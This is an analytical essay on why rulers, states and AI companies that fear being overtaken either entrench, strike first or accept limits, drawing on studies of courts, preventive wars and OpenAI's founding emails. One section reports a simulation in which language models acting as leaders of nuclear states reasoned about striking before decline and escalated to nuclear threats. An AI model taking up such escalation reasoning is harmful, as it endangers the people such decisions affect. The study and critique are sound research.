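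When demand for insurance rose within a country, its courts tended to become more independent in practice, even after the researchers controlled for national income and the age of the democracy. But causation could also run the other way, because obedient courts make it easier to punish former leaders. The researchers therefore used instruments, which are factors that should affect the courts only by changing the demand for insurance.

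The main instrument multiplied a country's oil production by 1 plus the share of former leaders punished in neighbouring countries. Oil money lets a government spend without raising taxes, which helps it win elections, and the punishment of leaders in neighbouring countries may show politicians what could happen to them. A second instrument used foreign aid in place of oil. With both instruments, moving from a fairly low demand for insurance (0.37) to a fairly high one (0.57) was associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in judicial independence, which is a large change.

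The instruments are open to doubt. A government with oil money may care less about courts that reassure investors, and some aid pays for judicial reform directly. Development agencies spent an estimated $700 million promoting such reform and the rule of law in the 1990s. Neighbouring countries also often share a history of military rule, which could affect both their courts and the fate of their leaders. The two instruments only narrowly passed a test of whether their results were consistent (p = 0.08). Even a clear pass would have been weak evidence that the instruments are valid, because both rely on the same information about neighbours and could be wrong in the same way.

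The measure of competition is also a problem because it counts the seats held by the opposition. A government that faces a strong opposition may leave the courts alone because it lacks the votes to attack them, even if it doesn't want their protection later. In more than half of the observations, no former leader had been punished, so the measured demand for insurance was simply the competition score.

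### Evidence that insecure politicians lean on the courts

Popova (2012), in *Judges and Politicians*, argues that in many countries insecurity leads governments to interfere more with the courts. She tested this by comparing about 1,000 court decisions from Russia and Ukraine between 1998 and 2004. The two countries had similar laws and a shared Soviet legal tradition, but Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, faced a much stronger opposition than Vladimir Putin did. According to the insurance theory, this gave Kuchma more reason to leave the courts alone.

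Popova's chapter *The Role of Ukrainian and Russian Courts in the Provision of Free … Elections* covers 252 disputes over who could stand for parliament in Ukraine in 2002 and Russia in 2003. Government-backed candidates in both countries widely broke campaign rules, for example by using public buildings and employees, so impartial courts should have ruled against them more often than against others. Yet in Ukraine, a government-backed candidate with a realistic prospect of winning the seat had an 89 per cent probability of winning in court, 27 percentage points higher than a comparable opposition candidate's. In Russia the advantage was about 12 points, which could have been due to chance.

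A second chapter, *The Role of Ukrainian and Russian Courts in the Provision of Press Freedom*, examines 800 defamation suits against newspapers and broadcasters, 695 of them Russian. Among Ukrainian plaintiffs who held no national office, siding with the opposition roughly halved the chance of winning. In Russia, a plaintiff's attitude to the Kremlin made little difference. When Ukrainians close to the government won, their typical award was more than three times as large as the opposition's. Suing only with strong cases might explain why government allies won more often, but it does not explain their larger awards.

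Such awards could close a newspaper. *Vseukrainskie Vedomosti*, a Ukrainian paper with financial links to a rival of Kuchma, reported rumours that the football club Dynamo might sell its star player to Italy. The club's owner, a leading Kuchma supporter, sued for $1.75 million. In 1998 a court froze the paper's assets, and it shut down just before the parliamentary elections. The player moved to Milan the following year.

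Popova's theory of strategic pressure offers three reasons why competition can make courts less independent. An insecure government gains more from obedient courts, which can disqualify its challengers or prosecute their financial backers. It can pressure judges as easily as a secure government can, because it can use tax inspectors, court budgets and private threats, none of which requires a parliamentary majority. Many more cases also become politically important in a close contest, such as a business dispute in which one of the companies funds the opposition, so more judges come under pressure and each finds it harder to resist alone.

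A secure government, by contrast, can be indifferent to how most court cases end, and it has other ways to get what it wants. Putin's government, for instance, changed the rules for registering parties in time for the 2007 elections, and according to Popova this change effectively killed two liberal parties. The greater independence of Russian courts therefore did not show that the government had accepted limits on its power.

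The evidence that judges were more biased in Ukraine than in Russia is weaker than the evidence of bias within Ukraine. In the election cases, Popova's statistical estimate of the advantage for the government's candidates is about two thirds as large in Russia as in Ukraine, with wide margins of error. The sample of defamation cases came mainly from groups that defend journalists. Plaintiffs won more often in this sample than in official statistics, but the gap was similar in both countries. Russian judges also had better formal protection from politicians, which might explain why they were less biased. Popova argues, based partly on interviews, that politicians in both countries could easily get around such protection.

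Russia's regions allow a comparison under the same national laws. Governors were much less secure than Putin, winning re-election only about two thirds of the time between 1991 and 2002. As Popova's theory predicts, allies of regional governments were about 20 percentage points more likely than other plaintiffs to win a defamation suit. But governors had more leverage over the courts than most politicians do, because they provided money to courts that sometimes could not afford pens and paper. Judges might therefore have favoured the governors' allies even if the governors had been secure.

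### Why the same fear can lead to opposite choices

The insurance theory and Popova's theory both start with a government that fears losing office, and a simple example can illustrate both. Suppose losing office would leave a government worse off by 100. Independent courts would halve this loss in a mature democracy, but reduce it by only a fifth in an emerging one, where the next government might ignore them. In either case, living under such courts makes the government worse off by 5.

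Pressuring the courts instead would lower the government's chance of losing. In a mature democracy, where parties have many donors and local branches, the chance would fall by only 5 percentage points, and the government would lose 20 points to public anger. In an emerging democracy, where one ruling can remove the leader on whom a whole party depends, the chance would fall by 30 points, and the government would lose only 5 to public anger. A secure government could gain at most 5 points from pressuring the courts, because its chance of losing is already only 5 per cent.

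| Government | Chance of losing office | Net value of independent courts | Net value of leaning on the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure, mature democracy | 50% | 20 | −15 |
| Insecure, emerging democracy | 50% | 5 | 25 |
| Secure, emerging democracy | 5% | −4 | 0 |

The two insecure governments have the same chance of losing and would lose the same amount, but they make opposite choices. If the loss doubled to 200, each would favour its choice by a wider margin. Evidence that politicians fear punishment after leaving office is therefore not enough to predict what they will do. Their choice also depends on how well the courts would protect them and how much controlling the courts would improve their odds.

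Popova adds that politicians in mature and emerging democracies face different kinds of uncertainty. In a mature democracy, they do not know who will win the next election, but they know another will follow under much the same rules. In an emerging democracy, they may not know whether officials will count the votes honestly or whether the constitution will last. This makes them care less about the distant future, when insurance against losing power would help them. A contest that could leave one side permanently in control resembles the situation in an emerging democracy more than that in a mature one.

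### Whether the two sides describe different countries

Popova limits her theory to regimes that are neither established democracies nor firm autocracies. She expects the insurance theory to apply once a democracy has matured, so in her view the two theories mostly apply to different kinds of regime.

*Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (Aydın 2013) found this kind of pattern in 97 democracies, using averages for 2000 to 2008. Experts rated the independence of each country's courts from 0 to 10, and Aydın measured competition by how close the two largest parties were in seats. In the statistical model, as competition rises from its lowest level to its highest, the predicted rating falls from about 6 to 2 in a country with weak protection of civil liberties, and rises from about 4 to 7 in an otherwise identical country with strong protection. Competition had no clear effect in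 countries between these extremes.

Aydın uses Ecuador as an example of a developing democracy. In 2004, after opponents tried to impeach President Lucio Gutiérrez, he and his allies in Congress dismissed 27 of the 31 Supreme Court judges and replaced them with supporters. The new judges dropped corruption charges against two former presidents, mass protests followed, and Congress removed Gutiérrez from office. A government that tries to entrench itself can therefore lose power as a result.

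Aydın compared countries with one another rather than over time, and acknowledges that independent courts could themselves affect competition. But Popova reached a similar result in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Democracies*, which used different data, from the World Bank, to test her theory beyond the former communist countries. Competition was associated with weaker courts in new democracies, and the relationship gradually reversed as democracies matured. She measured judicial independence with a general index of the rule of law, which also reflects things such as crime and policing.

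Some of the conflict remains. The 85-country study predicts the strongest demand for independent courts where elections are close and former leaders have often gone to prison or into exile. Many such places are new democracies, where Popova expects governments to put the most pressure on courts. The researchers controlled for each democracy's age but estimated a single average effect of the demand for insurance, which could hide an opposite effect in the youngest democracies. They also suggest that their prediction might reverse where politicians see the stakes as existential and believe the courts have taken a side, because an independent court would then look like a threat.

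Another difference is that Ginsburg studied how politicians designed constitutional courts, whereas Popova studied how ordinary judges decided cases that affected the next election. A government can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Ukraine had the largest constitutional court of Ginsburg's eighteen countries, and ordinary citizens or courts could bring questions to it. The insurance theory predicts roughly this for a country without a dominant party, yet Ukraine's lower courts favoured the government.

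The insurance theory can also be tested in autocracies, since many hold elections that the opposition has some chance of winning. Some political scientists argue that competition should encourage independent courts even more there than in democracies, because autocrats have more to fear from losing power. Popova's reasoning suggests the opposite, because autocrats also have more to gain from obedient judges.

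### Rulers who expel their partners

Some rulers share power with rivals who could overthrow them. Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, asks why rulers in sub-Saharan Africa so often drove other ethnic groups out of government, even though this made civil war more likely. The danger was greatest where several factions jointly controlled the army and the security services, and none could be sure the others would not use their soldiers to seize power. When one faction took precautions, the others became more suspicious, as in the security dilemma between states.

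A ruler could reduce the risk of a coup by expelling a rival faction, whose members then lost their positions in the capital and the army. But the expelled members might organise a rebellion in the countryside, where the ruler had lost the partners who could have helped keep order. Roessler found that exclusion replaced the risk of a coup with a risk of civil war. Rulers were especially likely to expel the allies who had helped them take power, probably because those allies had already shown they could carry out a coup.

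This resembles a contest between armed states more than an election does. The partners already shared power and would all have been better off avoiding a civil war, but no court could guarantee the safety of a partner that gave up its soldiers. A ruler could face a coup at any moment, while a rebellion would take time to organise and might fail. The evidence comes from personal regimes in one region, so it applies less to countries where parties or parliaments can restrain the ruler.

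### Voters who expect the other side to cheat

Voters can encourage entrenchment by supporting politicians who break democratic rules. Braley, Lenz and colleagues (2023), in *Why Voters Who Value Democracy Participate in Democratic Backsliding*, asked whether Americans support such politicians partly because they expect the other party to break the rules first. In a survey of 1,973 people, supporters of each party were willing to break democratic norms to the extent that they thought the other party's supporters were willing to.

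That link could arise simply because people assume that others think as they do. The researchers therefore ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, in which they told participants that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than the participants had believed. The participants then became more committed to those norms and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them. So some of the willingness to break the norms came from fear, as in the laboratory games where players struck first even though they could gain only safety.

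A replication in Germany supported these findings, but results from Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom went against them, so the remedy may depend on the country. It can work only where people think worse of their opponents than the facts justify. The experiments also measured only what people said they would do. Politicians who want to break the rules can use the same mechanism in reverse, by accusing their opponents of planning to break them first.

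### Uncertainty in the laboratory

In real politics, uncertainty about who will win is mixed with mistrust, unequal power and chances to cheat. An experiment can remove these and test whether people share more simply because they don't know their position. In *Is the Veil of Ignorance Only a Concept about Risk?*, Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) had participants decide how much money to move from a richer position to a poorer one. Some knew they would get the richer position, while others had an even chance of either. A third group faced the same gamble with nobody else's money at stake, which showed how much of any extra sharing came from dislike of risk.

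Both men and women chose more equal shares because they might end up in the poorer position. Only the women also showed a concern for equality itself. This supports Buchanan's view that real uncertainty can make people favour redistribution even if they care only about themselves. But the experimenter assigned the positions at random and enforced the chosen division, so participants could neither improve their odds of being rich nor take the money back afterwards. Kuchma's government could improve its odds by pressuring judges, and Roessler's rulers feared that their partners would go back on the agreed division.

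## Whether declining states have struck first

Great powers overtake one another far less often than governments face elections, so the evidence on states consists of a few cases and some statistical work. Examples of preventive war are easy to find in hindsight, because almost every war involved some leader who feared the future. A fair test must also include declining states that could have attacked but did not.

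### Germany's fear of Russia in 1914

In 1914 Germany had probably the best army in Europe, but Russia was recovering fast from its defeat by Japan in 1905. A new Russian programme would add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would carry troops to the German border faster. The railways worried German generals because their war plan, usually called the Schlieffen Plan, depended on defeating France before Russia had finished mobilising.

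In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, reportedly told Foreign Secretary Gottlieb von Jagow that Russia would be fully armed in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. In July Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg said that Russia kept growing and weighed on Germany like a nightmare. In 1918 he admitted privately that the war had been, in a sense, preventive.

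Copeland regards Germany's part in starting the First World War as a clear case of preventive war. In his account, Bethmann and his colleagues wanted a major war in July 1914, rather than merely risking one, because Germany's military lead was at its height and its long-term prospects against Russia were poor. He argues that they also manoeuvred Russia into mobilising first, so that Germans would blame Russia and support the war. Bethmann urged Austria-Hungary to accept a compromise in the last days of July, but Copeland thinks this was for show.

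The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks Bethmann meant it. In his view, German leaders had accepted the risk of a major war but tried to draw back once Britain seemed likely to join in. Copeland and the historian Stephen Schuker replied to Trachtenberg in a forum published by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online network of historians and political scientists. According to the forum's introduction, it is no surprise that leaders at the time misunderstood each other if disinterested scholars still cannot agree after a century. The sources are also imperfect, since Jagow wrote down Moltke's remarks only after the war, and the diary that records Bethmann's nightmare may include passages its author rewrote later.

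Even if Copeland is right about July 1914, fear of Russia does not explain why Germany waited until then. Germany's odds had been better in 1905, when defeat and revolution had crippled Russia, but it did not attack. In 1887 German generals had urged an attack on Russia, and Chancellor Otto von Bismarck had refused. The political scientist Dong Sun Lee contrasts 1914 with earlier shifts in power that passed peacefully, and examines how the Schlieffen Plan affected both Germany's motive for preventive war and its opportunities for diplomacy. War looked feasible because the plan seemed to offer a quick victory. But the plan would stop working once Russia could mobilise faster, so German leaders, who already feared decline, also had a deadline.

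Britain was also losing ground before 1914, as Germany built a fleet to rival its own. Admiral John Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that the navy should destroy the German fleet in harbour, and the king thought he must be mad. Instead, Britain built more battleships than Germany and settled its quarrels with France and Russia. It had less reason to attack than Germany did because it could still slow or stop its decline.

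### A nuclear monopoly that the United States did not use

From 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its leaders expected a hostile Soviet Union to build them eventually, so they could foresee a large shift in power. The United States still did not attack, which suggests that fear of decline is not enough by itself to cause a war.

Some Americans wanted to use the country's atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any untrustworthy country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. A few days later President Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of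 dictators. The air force then suspended General Orvil Anderson, who ran its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week.

U.S. officials secretly considered attacking the Soviet Union first. NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950, predicted that by 1954 the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to seriously damage the United States. It still rejected a surprise attack, arguing that one would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning much of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find it repugnant. President Eisenhower privately wondered about preventive war in 1953, but about a year later he approved a policy that ruled it out.

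The American atomic monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In 1949 a committee of officers studied the air force's plan to attack seventy Soviet cities and concluded that it would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not prevent the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The monopoly did not seem about to end, either. In July 1949, a few weeks before the first Soviet test, American intelligence thought the most likely date for that test was mid-1953.

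Preventive-war theorists can explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. An attack would probably have failed, and the United States would have lost its allies in Europe. By the time it had enough bombs for a decisive attack, the Soviet Union could hit back. But American leaders also gave moral reasons, and no one can tell whether they would have attacked if it had looked easy. The case does show that a state can be the only one with a revolutionary weapon and still lack a decisive strategic advantage.

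### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to plants that made bomb fuel. It would license harmless uses of atomic energy and send inspectors anywhere. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

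The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the steps in the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and then discuss supervision. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent.

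Baruch's proposed long-run arrangement was fairly impartial. No country would have had the bomb and none could have blocked its own punishment, so a government that didn't know whether it was the American or the Soviet one might well have accepted it. But the transition favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme, while the United States kept its bombs until the final stages and would still have known how to build more after giving them up. The United States also had little to lose from abolishing the veto, because most members of the United Nations were then on its side.

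Everyone knew which country had the bomb, so nobody negotiated behind a veil of uncertainty. Each side feared that the other would take its concessions and then stop cooperating, and neither could guarantee that it would continue. But better terms might not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and he might have rejected any scheme that let foreign inspectors move freely around the country.

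### Fixing the ratio of battleships

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were beginning an expensive race to build battleships, and its outcome was hard to predict. Britain had the largest fleet but was deep in debt after the First World War. The United States had the money to outbuild everyone, but Congress might refuse to spend it. Japan was spending nearly a third of its government's budget on the navy.

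In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships and largely stopped building new ones for ten years.

Uncertainty helped the three leading navies reach agreement, because none could count on winning the naval race at a price it was willing to pay. But the tonnage shares followed existing strength, so rivals ignorant of their own position would not have chosen them. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted that his country could not outbuild the United States. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams, which showed that it would settle for 60 per cent of the American tonnage although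 it was asking for 70.

The treaty did protect the weaker side in another way. The United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases across much of the western Pacific. Without such bases, their larger fleets would have struggled to attack Japan, so Japan could feel fairly safe with a smaller navy. Compliance was also easy to check because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide.

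The treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, so the signatories raced to build them. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed most of this gap but infuriated many Japanese officers, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had forced it through. In 1934 Japan demanded equality with the United States and Britain. When they refused, Japan withdrew legally by giving the two years' notice that the original treaty required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan's new leaders valued the treaty less than the chance to build without limits.

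In 1940 Congress ordered an enormous expansion of the American navy, and Japanese planners expected their fleet's strength to fall from about 70 per cent of the American navy's in 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944. An American oil embargo gave Japan even less time, and it attacked in December 1941. The contrast with 1922, when Japan accepted limits on its navy, fits the bargaining model. In that model, rivals are more likely to make a deal when they are equally unsure of their future strength, and a state is more likely to attack when it knows it will decline rapidly. But the comparison is imperfect because by 1941 Japan was also fighting to conquer China and had far more aggressive leaders.

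### Counting wars and power shifts

The best-known count comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, whose book *Destined for War* (2017) popularised the phrase "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Allison found sixteen such cases in the past five hundred years, and twelve ended in war. The four exceptions were Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France with Germany since the 1990s.

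Critics object to how Allison chose the cases. The political scientist Joseph Nye points out that Britain let Prussia create a powerful German empire in the nineteenth century and fought it only half a century later, and he asks whether that is one case or two. Peaceful transitions are also easier to overlook than wars. If Allison missed eight of them, the share ending in war would be twelve out of twenty-four, or half. A share of 75 per cent also means little without a comparison, because great powers in earlier centuries often fought each other whether or not one was overtaking the other.

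Allison's count records only whether a war occurred, so it also does not test whether the declining side attacks first. He lists 1914 as a contest between a rising Germany and a ruling Britain, whereas Nye stresses Germany's fear of a rising Russia. Japan was rising when it attacked Russia in 1904, but Levy counts that attack as preventive. A state can gain on one rival while falling behind another, or grow overall while losing a local advantage, so a researcher looking for a declining state can often find one.

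The political scientist Barry Posen interprets Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a preventive war, according to the foreign-policy magazine India's World. On this view, Russia feared that Western help would make Ukraine too strong to coerce later. Most of the same facts also fit the view that Vladimir Putin simply wanted to control Ukraine.

Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tried to avoid such judgements by measuring expected decline statistically. Earlier studies mostly used shifts in power that researchers could observe, but leaders who fear decline are reacting to a shift that has not yet happened. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) therefore uses a model to predict each state's future power and, from that, its future chance of winning a war. As a state's expected chance of winning rises, a rival becomes more likely to start a war against it, as preventive-war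 theory predicts.

An expected shift in power can raise the risk of war without making war likely. Suppose two rivals ordinarily have a one-in-a-thousand chance of war in a given year. If an expected shift tripled that risk, they would still have a 99.7 per cent chance of staying at peace that year. Bell and Johnson also use forecasts as a proxy for what leaders believed, which may have been different. Governments can badly misjudge when a rival will catch up, as American intelligence did in 1949.

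*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) develops a model in which unlikely but extreme shifts in power are more dangerous than likely but milder ones. This is compatible with the earlier finding that doubt about decline favours peace, which compared shifts of the same size. The paper also finds that war becomes more likely when governments pay higher interest on their debts, and supports this with data on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992. One plausible reason is that a rising state can compensate a declining one by borrowing against its future income, which is easier when interest rates are low.

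### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A state about to acquire nuclear weapons is a good test case for preventive-war theory because the shift in power is large and other states can often foresee it. Fuhrmann finds in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attackers have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Such attacks are still relatively rare, although states have seriously considered others.

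Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so. Contrary to earlier arguments, they found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation deterred attackers. States were more likely to attack when they expected the other country to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and were then willing to accept "substantial costs".

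A history of violent conflict between the two countries was one sign of such a threat. Its estimated effect was 2.845 on the statistical model's scale (standard error 1.006). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is not. Other researchers later reproduced these figures from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

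These results apply to targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons. States have been more cautious about rivals that already had them. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities but decided against it. States have sometimes also held back from attacking rivals that had no nuclear weapons yet. American officials discussed striking China's programme in 1963 and 1964, but President Johnson chose to let the first test go ahead, even though relations were hostile and the two countries had fought in Korea a decade earlier.

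Attackers have also been wrong about their targets. Political Violence at a Glance describes the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as a preventive war to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. Inspectors later found that Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts such mistakes.

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel called its attack preemptive, but "preventive" is a better description, because American intelligence had reported in March that Iran was not building a bomb. Israel is widely believed to be the only country in the Middle East with nuclear weapons, so it was acting to preserve a monopoly. Burdette and Demelash expect an attack on AI to be most likely in the same situation. Iran's allies in Lebanon and Syria had recently suffered heavy defeats,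 which made this an unusually good time to strike.

The attack destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's known enrichment plants, but it also drove out the inspectors. On 12 June, Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about another plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. By November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported in June that the agency had no information about Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

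The attack did not settle the dispute either. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, this time partly to change its government, and the war was still going on in early December. In August, experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) warned that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs if it enriched the material further. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to let the inspectors return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

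The attackers did set Iran's programme back, and Iran has not tested a bomb. But a strike that has to be repeated demands more of the attacker than one that ends the threat. If an attacker had to strike every eight months, the interval between the two campaigns, it would need fifteen strikes in a decade. Each strike could also leave it less sure of what remained, as the 2025 attack did by ending inspections. Similarly, Saddam Hussein's government responded to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor by starting a larger programme in secret.

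### Language models in charge of declining powers

Researchers can run a simulated crisis many times, unlike a historical one such as July 1914. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games, either against each other or against copies of themselves, as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. In each turn, both players chose from thirty actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In some games, one state was a rising challenger and the other a declining leader.

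Payne found reasoning about closing windows of opportunity and acting before the balance shifted in all of these power-transition games. In one, Claude played the declining leader and wrote in its reasoning that it should act before its position deteriorated further. Payne concludes that the results support the core predictions of power-transition theory.

The instructions had already supplied much of this reasoning. They told the rising state that this was its "moment to challenge the established order". They told the declining state that appearing weak would speed up its decline and that backing down would set off challenges around the world. Payne also made one state the aggressor in every game, and in one version of the scenario it was the declining state. His example of reasoning about windows is the phrase "this opportunity may not come again", which some of Claude's answers attributed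 to the scenario. The scenario text that Payne printed does not include it.

Payne acknowledges that historical cues might have primed the models, but says that each model played both sides and that they behaved very differently under the same instructions. In the power-transition games, for example, GPT-5.2 was more restrained than its opponents and lost to them. The instructions therefore did not dictate every move, though the models might still not have thought of closing windows without the prompt. The difference in behavior also suggests that talk of a closing window is a poor guide to what a player will do.

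Deadlines seem to have had more effect on behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a fixed final turn. In open-ended games, it typically escalated no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, but with a deadline it typically went as far as threatening the enemy's cities. This resembles the effect of a deadline on Germany in 1914 or Japan in 1941. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including some in which defeat would mean the destruction of the player's government, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

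The rules also left little room for the bargains that might avert a preventive war. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and the winner was usually whoever gained enough territory, however much damage the fighting had done. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Human leaders must live with the damage, and they answer to allies, generals and voters. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in these games had also learned from human writing, including works on strategy, so they may have been repeating the theories that the games were meant to test.

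## What AI states and companies have done when they feared being overtaken

Companies and governments have already acted on the fear of being overtaken in advanced AI, though the competition has not yet led to a war between great powers or a treaty that limits them. They have mostly built faster, but have sometimes held a rival back or offered to limit themselves. Their motives are hard to judge because nearly everyone in the field claims to be protecting humanity. The most revealing evidence comes from OpenAI, whose founders' private emails became public after they fell out.

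### A laboratory founded so that Google would not win

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange.

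OpenAI's founders most feared DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory run by Demis Hassabis. On the day OpenAI launched, in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff huge counter-offers. The next day, OpenAI raised the salary of each member of the founding team by $100,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

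OpenAI's founders planned to race to build general AI and to share it. Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with a board of five, including himself and Musk, to settle doubtful cases. His colleague Greg Brockman hoped that many AI agents of similar ability would keep any one bad actor in check. This plan was not political insurance, because the founders meant to share as winners, on their own terms, and no rival had promised them anything if they lost.

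OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power. That July its research director, Ilya Sutskever, urged the company to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through exclusive access to a start-up's chip designs. The same month, Musk forwarded a news story about China's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project.

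### When the founders came to fear each other

In August and September 2017, the founders negotiated over who would control the for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and clear control at the start. He said this control would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen members, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. Brockman and Sutskever wanted an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would ever have absolute control of AGI.

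On 20 September the two of them wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been wrong to come so close to accepting. Musk had said he did not want to control AGI, but they feared he would keep control when the time came, "despite current intent to the contrary". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They all feared that Hassabis might create one, and the two argued that it made no sense to set up a structure in which Musk could become the dictator instead. They also told Altman they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive.

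This was a commitment problem inside one small organisation. Musk had argued that the others' greatest power was their ability to leave. Brockman and Sutskever answered that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. Threatening to resign would therefore be less effective when they needed it. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and the talks collapsed.

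OpenAI remained a non-profit for the time being. In January 2018 Musk told his colleagues that it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he concluded that only his car company, Tesla, could counter Google. He left OpenAI's board in February, and in 2023 he founded a competing laboratory, xAI.

The emails show that the founders privately discussed the danger of one person controlling AGI, but not that this fear outweighed ambition or money. Altman was trying to win over a rich donor who already worried about AI, and Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return had influenced their decisions. The selection is also partisan, because both sides in the lawsuit published what helped them. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal.

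### The promise to stop competing

The same fears led OpenAI to promise restraint. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should make clear it would not destroy the world in a race to the finish. He called this a "better red than dead" outlook, the reverse of the Cold War attitude that Rendall and colleagues warn about. But in the same email he asked for custom chips, a massive data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017.

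In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter also states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocating safety would not be enough. In 2019, when it set up a company to raise billions of dollars, OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing. It cited the charter's promise to assist a rival again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

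OpenAI asked for nothing in return, so the promise was not political insurance either. It would appeal to a company that thought a reckless race was worse than losing. OpenAI would decide which rivals deserved its trust and how close they were to success. The promise did not cover rivals it distrusted, even though the founders had started OpenAI because they distrusted a rival. It also did not specify what should happen if several laboratories approached AGI together.

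OpenAI has never announced that the trigger has been met. It came closest to combining with a rival in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and discussed a merger with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. The merger did not happen, and Altman returned within days.

In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out new principles that leave the promise out. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI has to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it goes further. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, the charter, including the promise, was still on the company's website in June. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about how and why its principles changed, but he did not explain what had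 happened to the promise.

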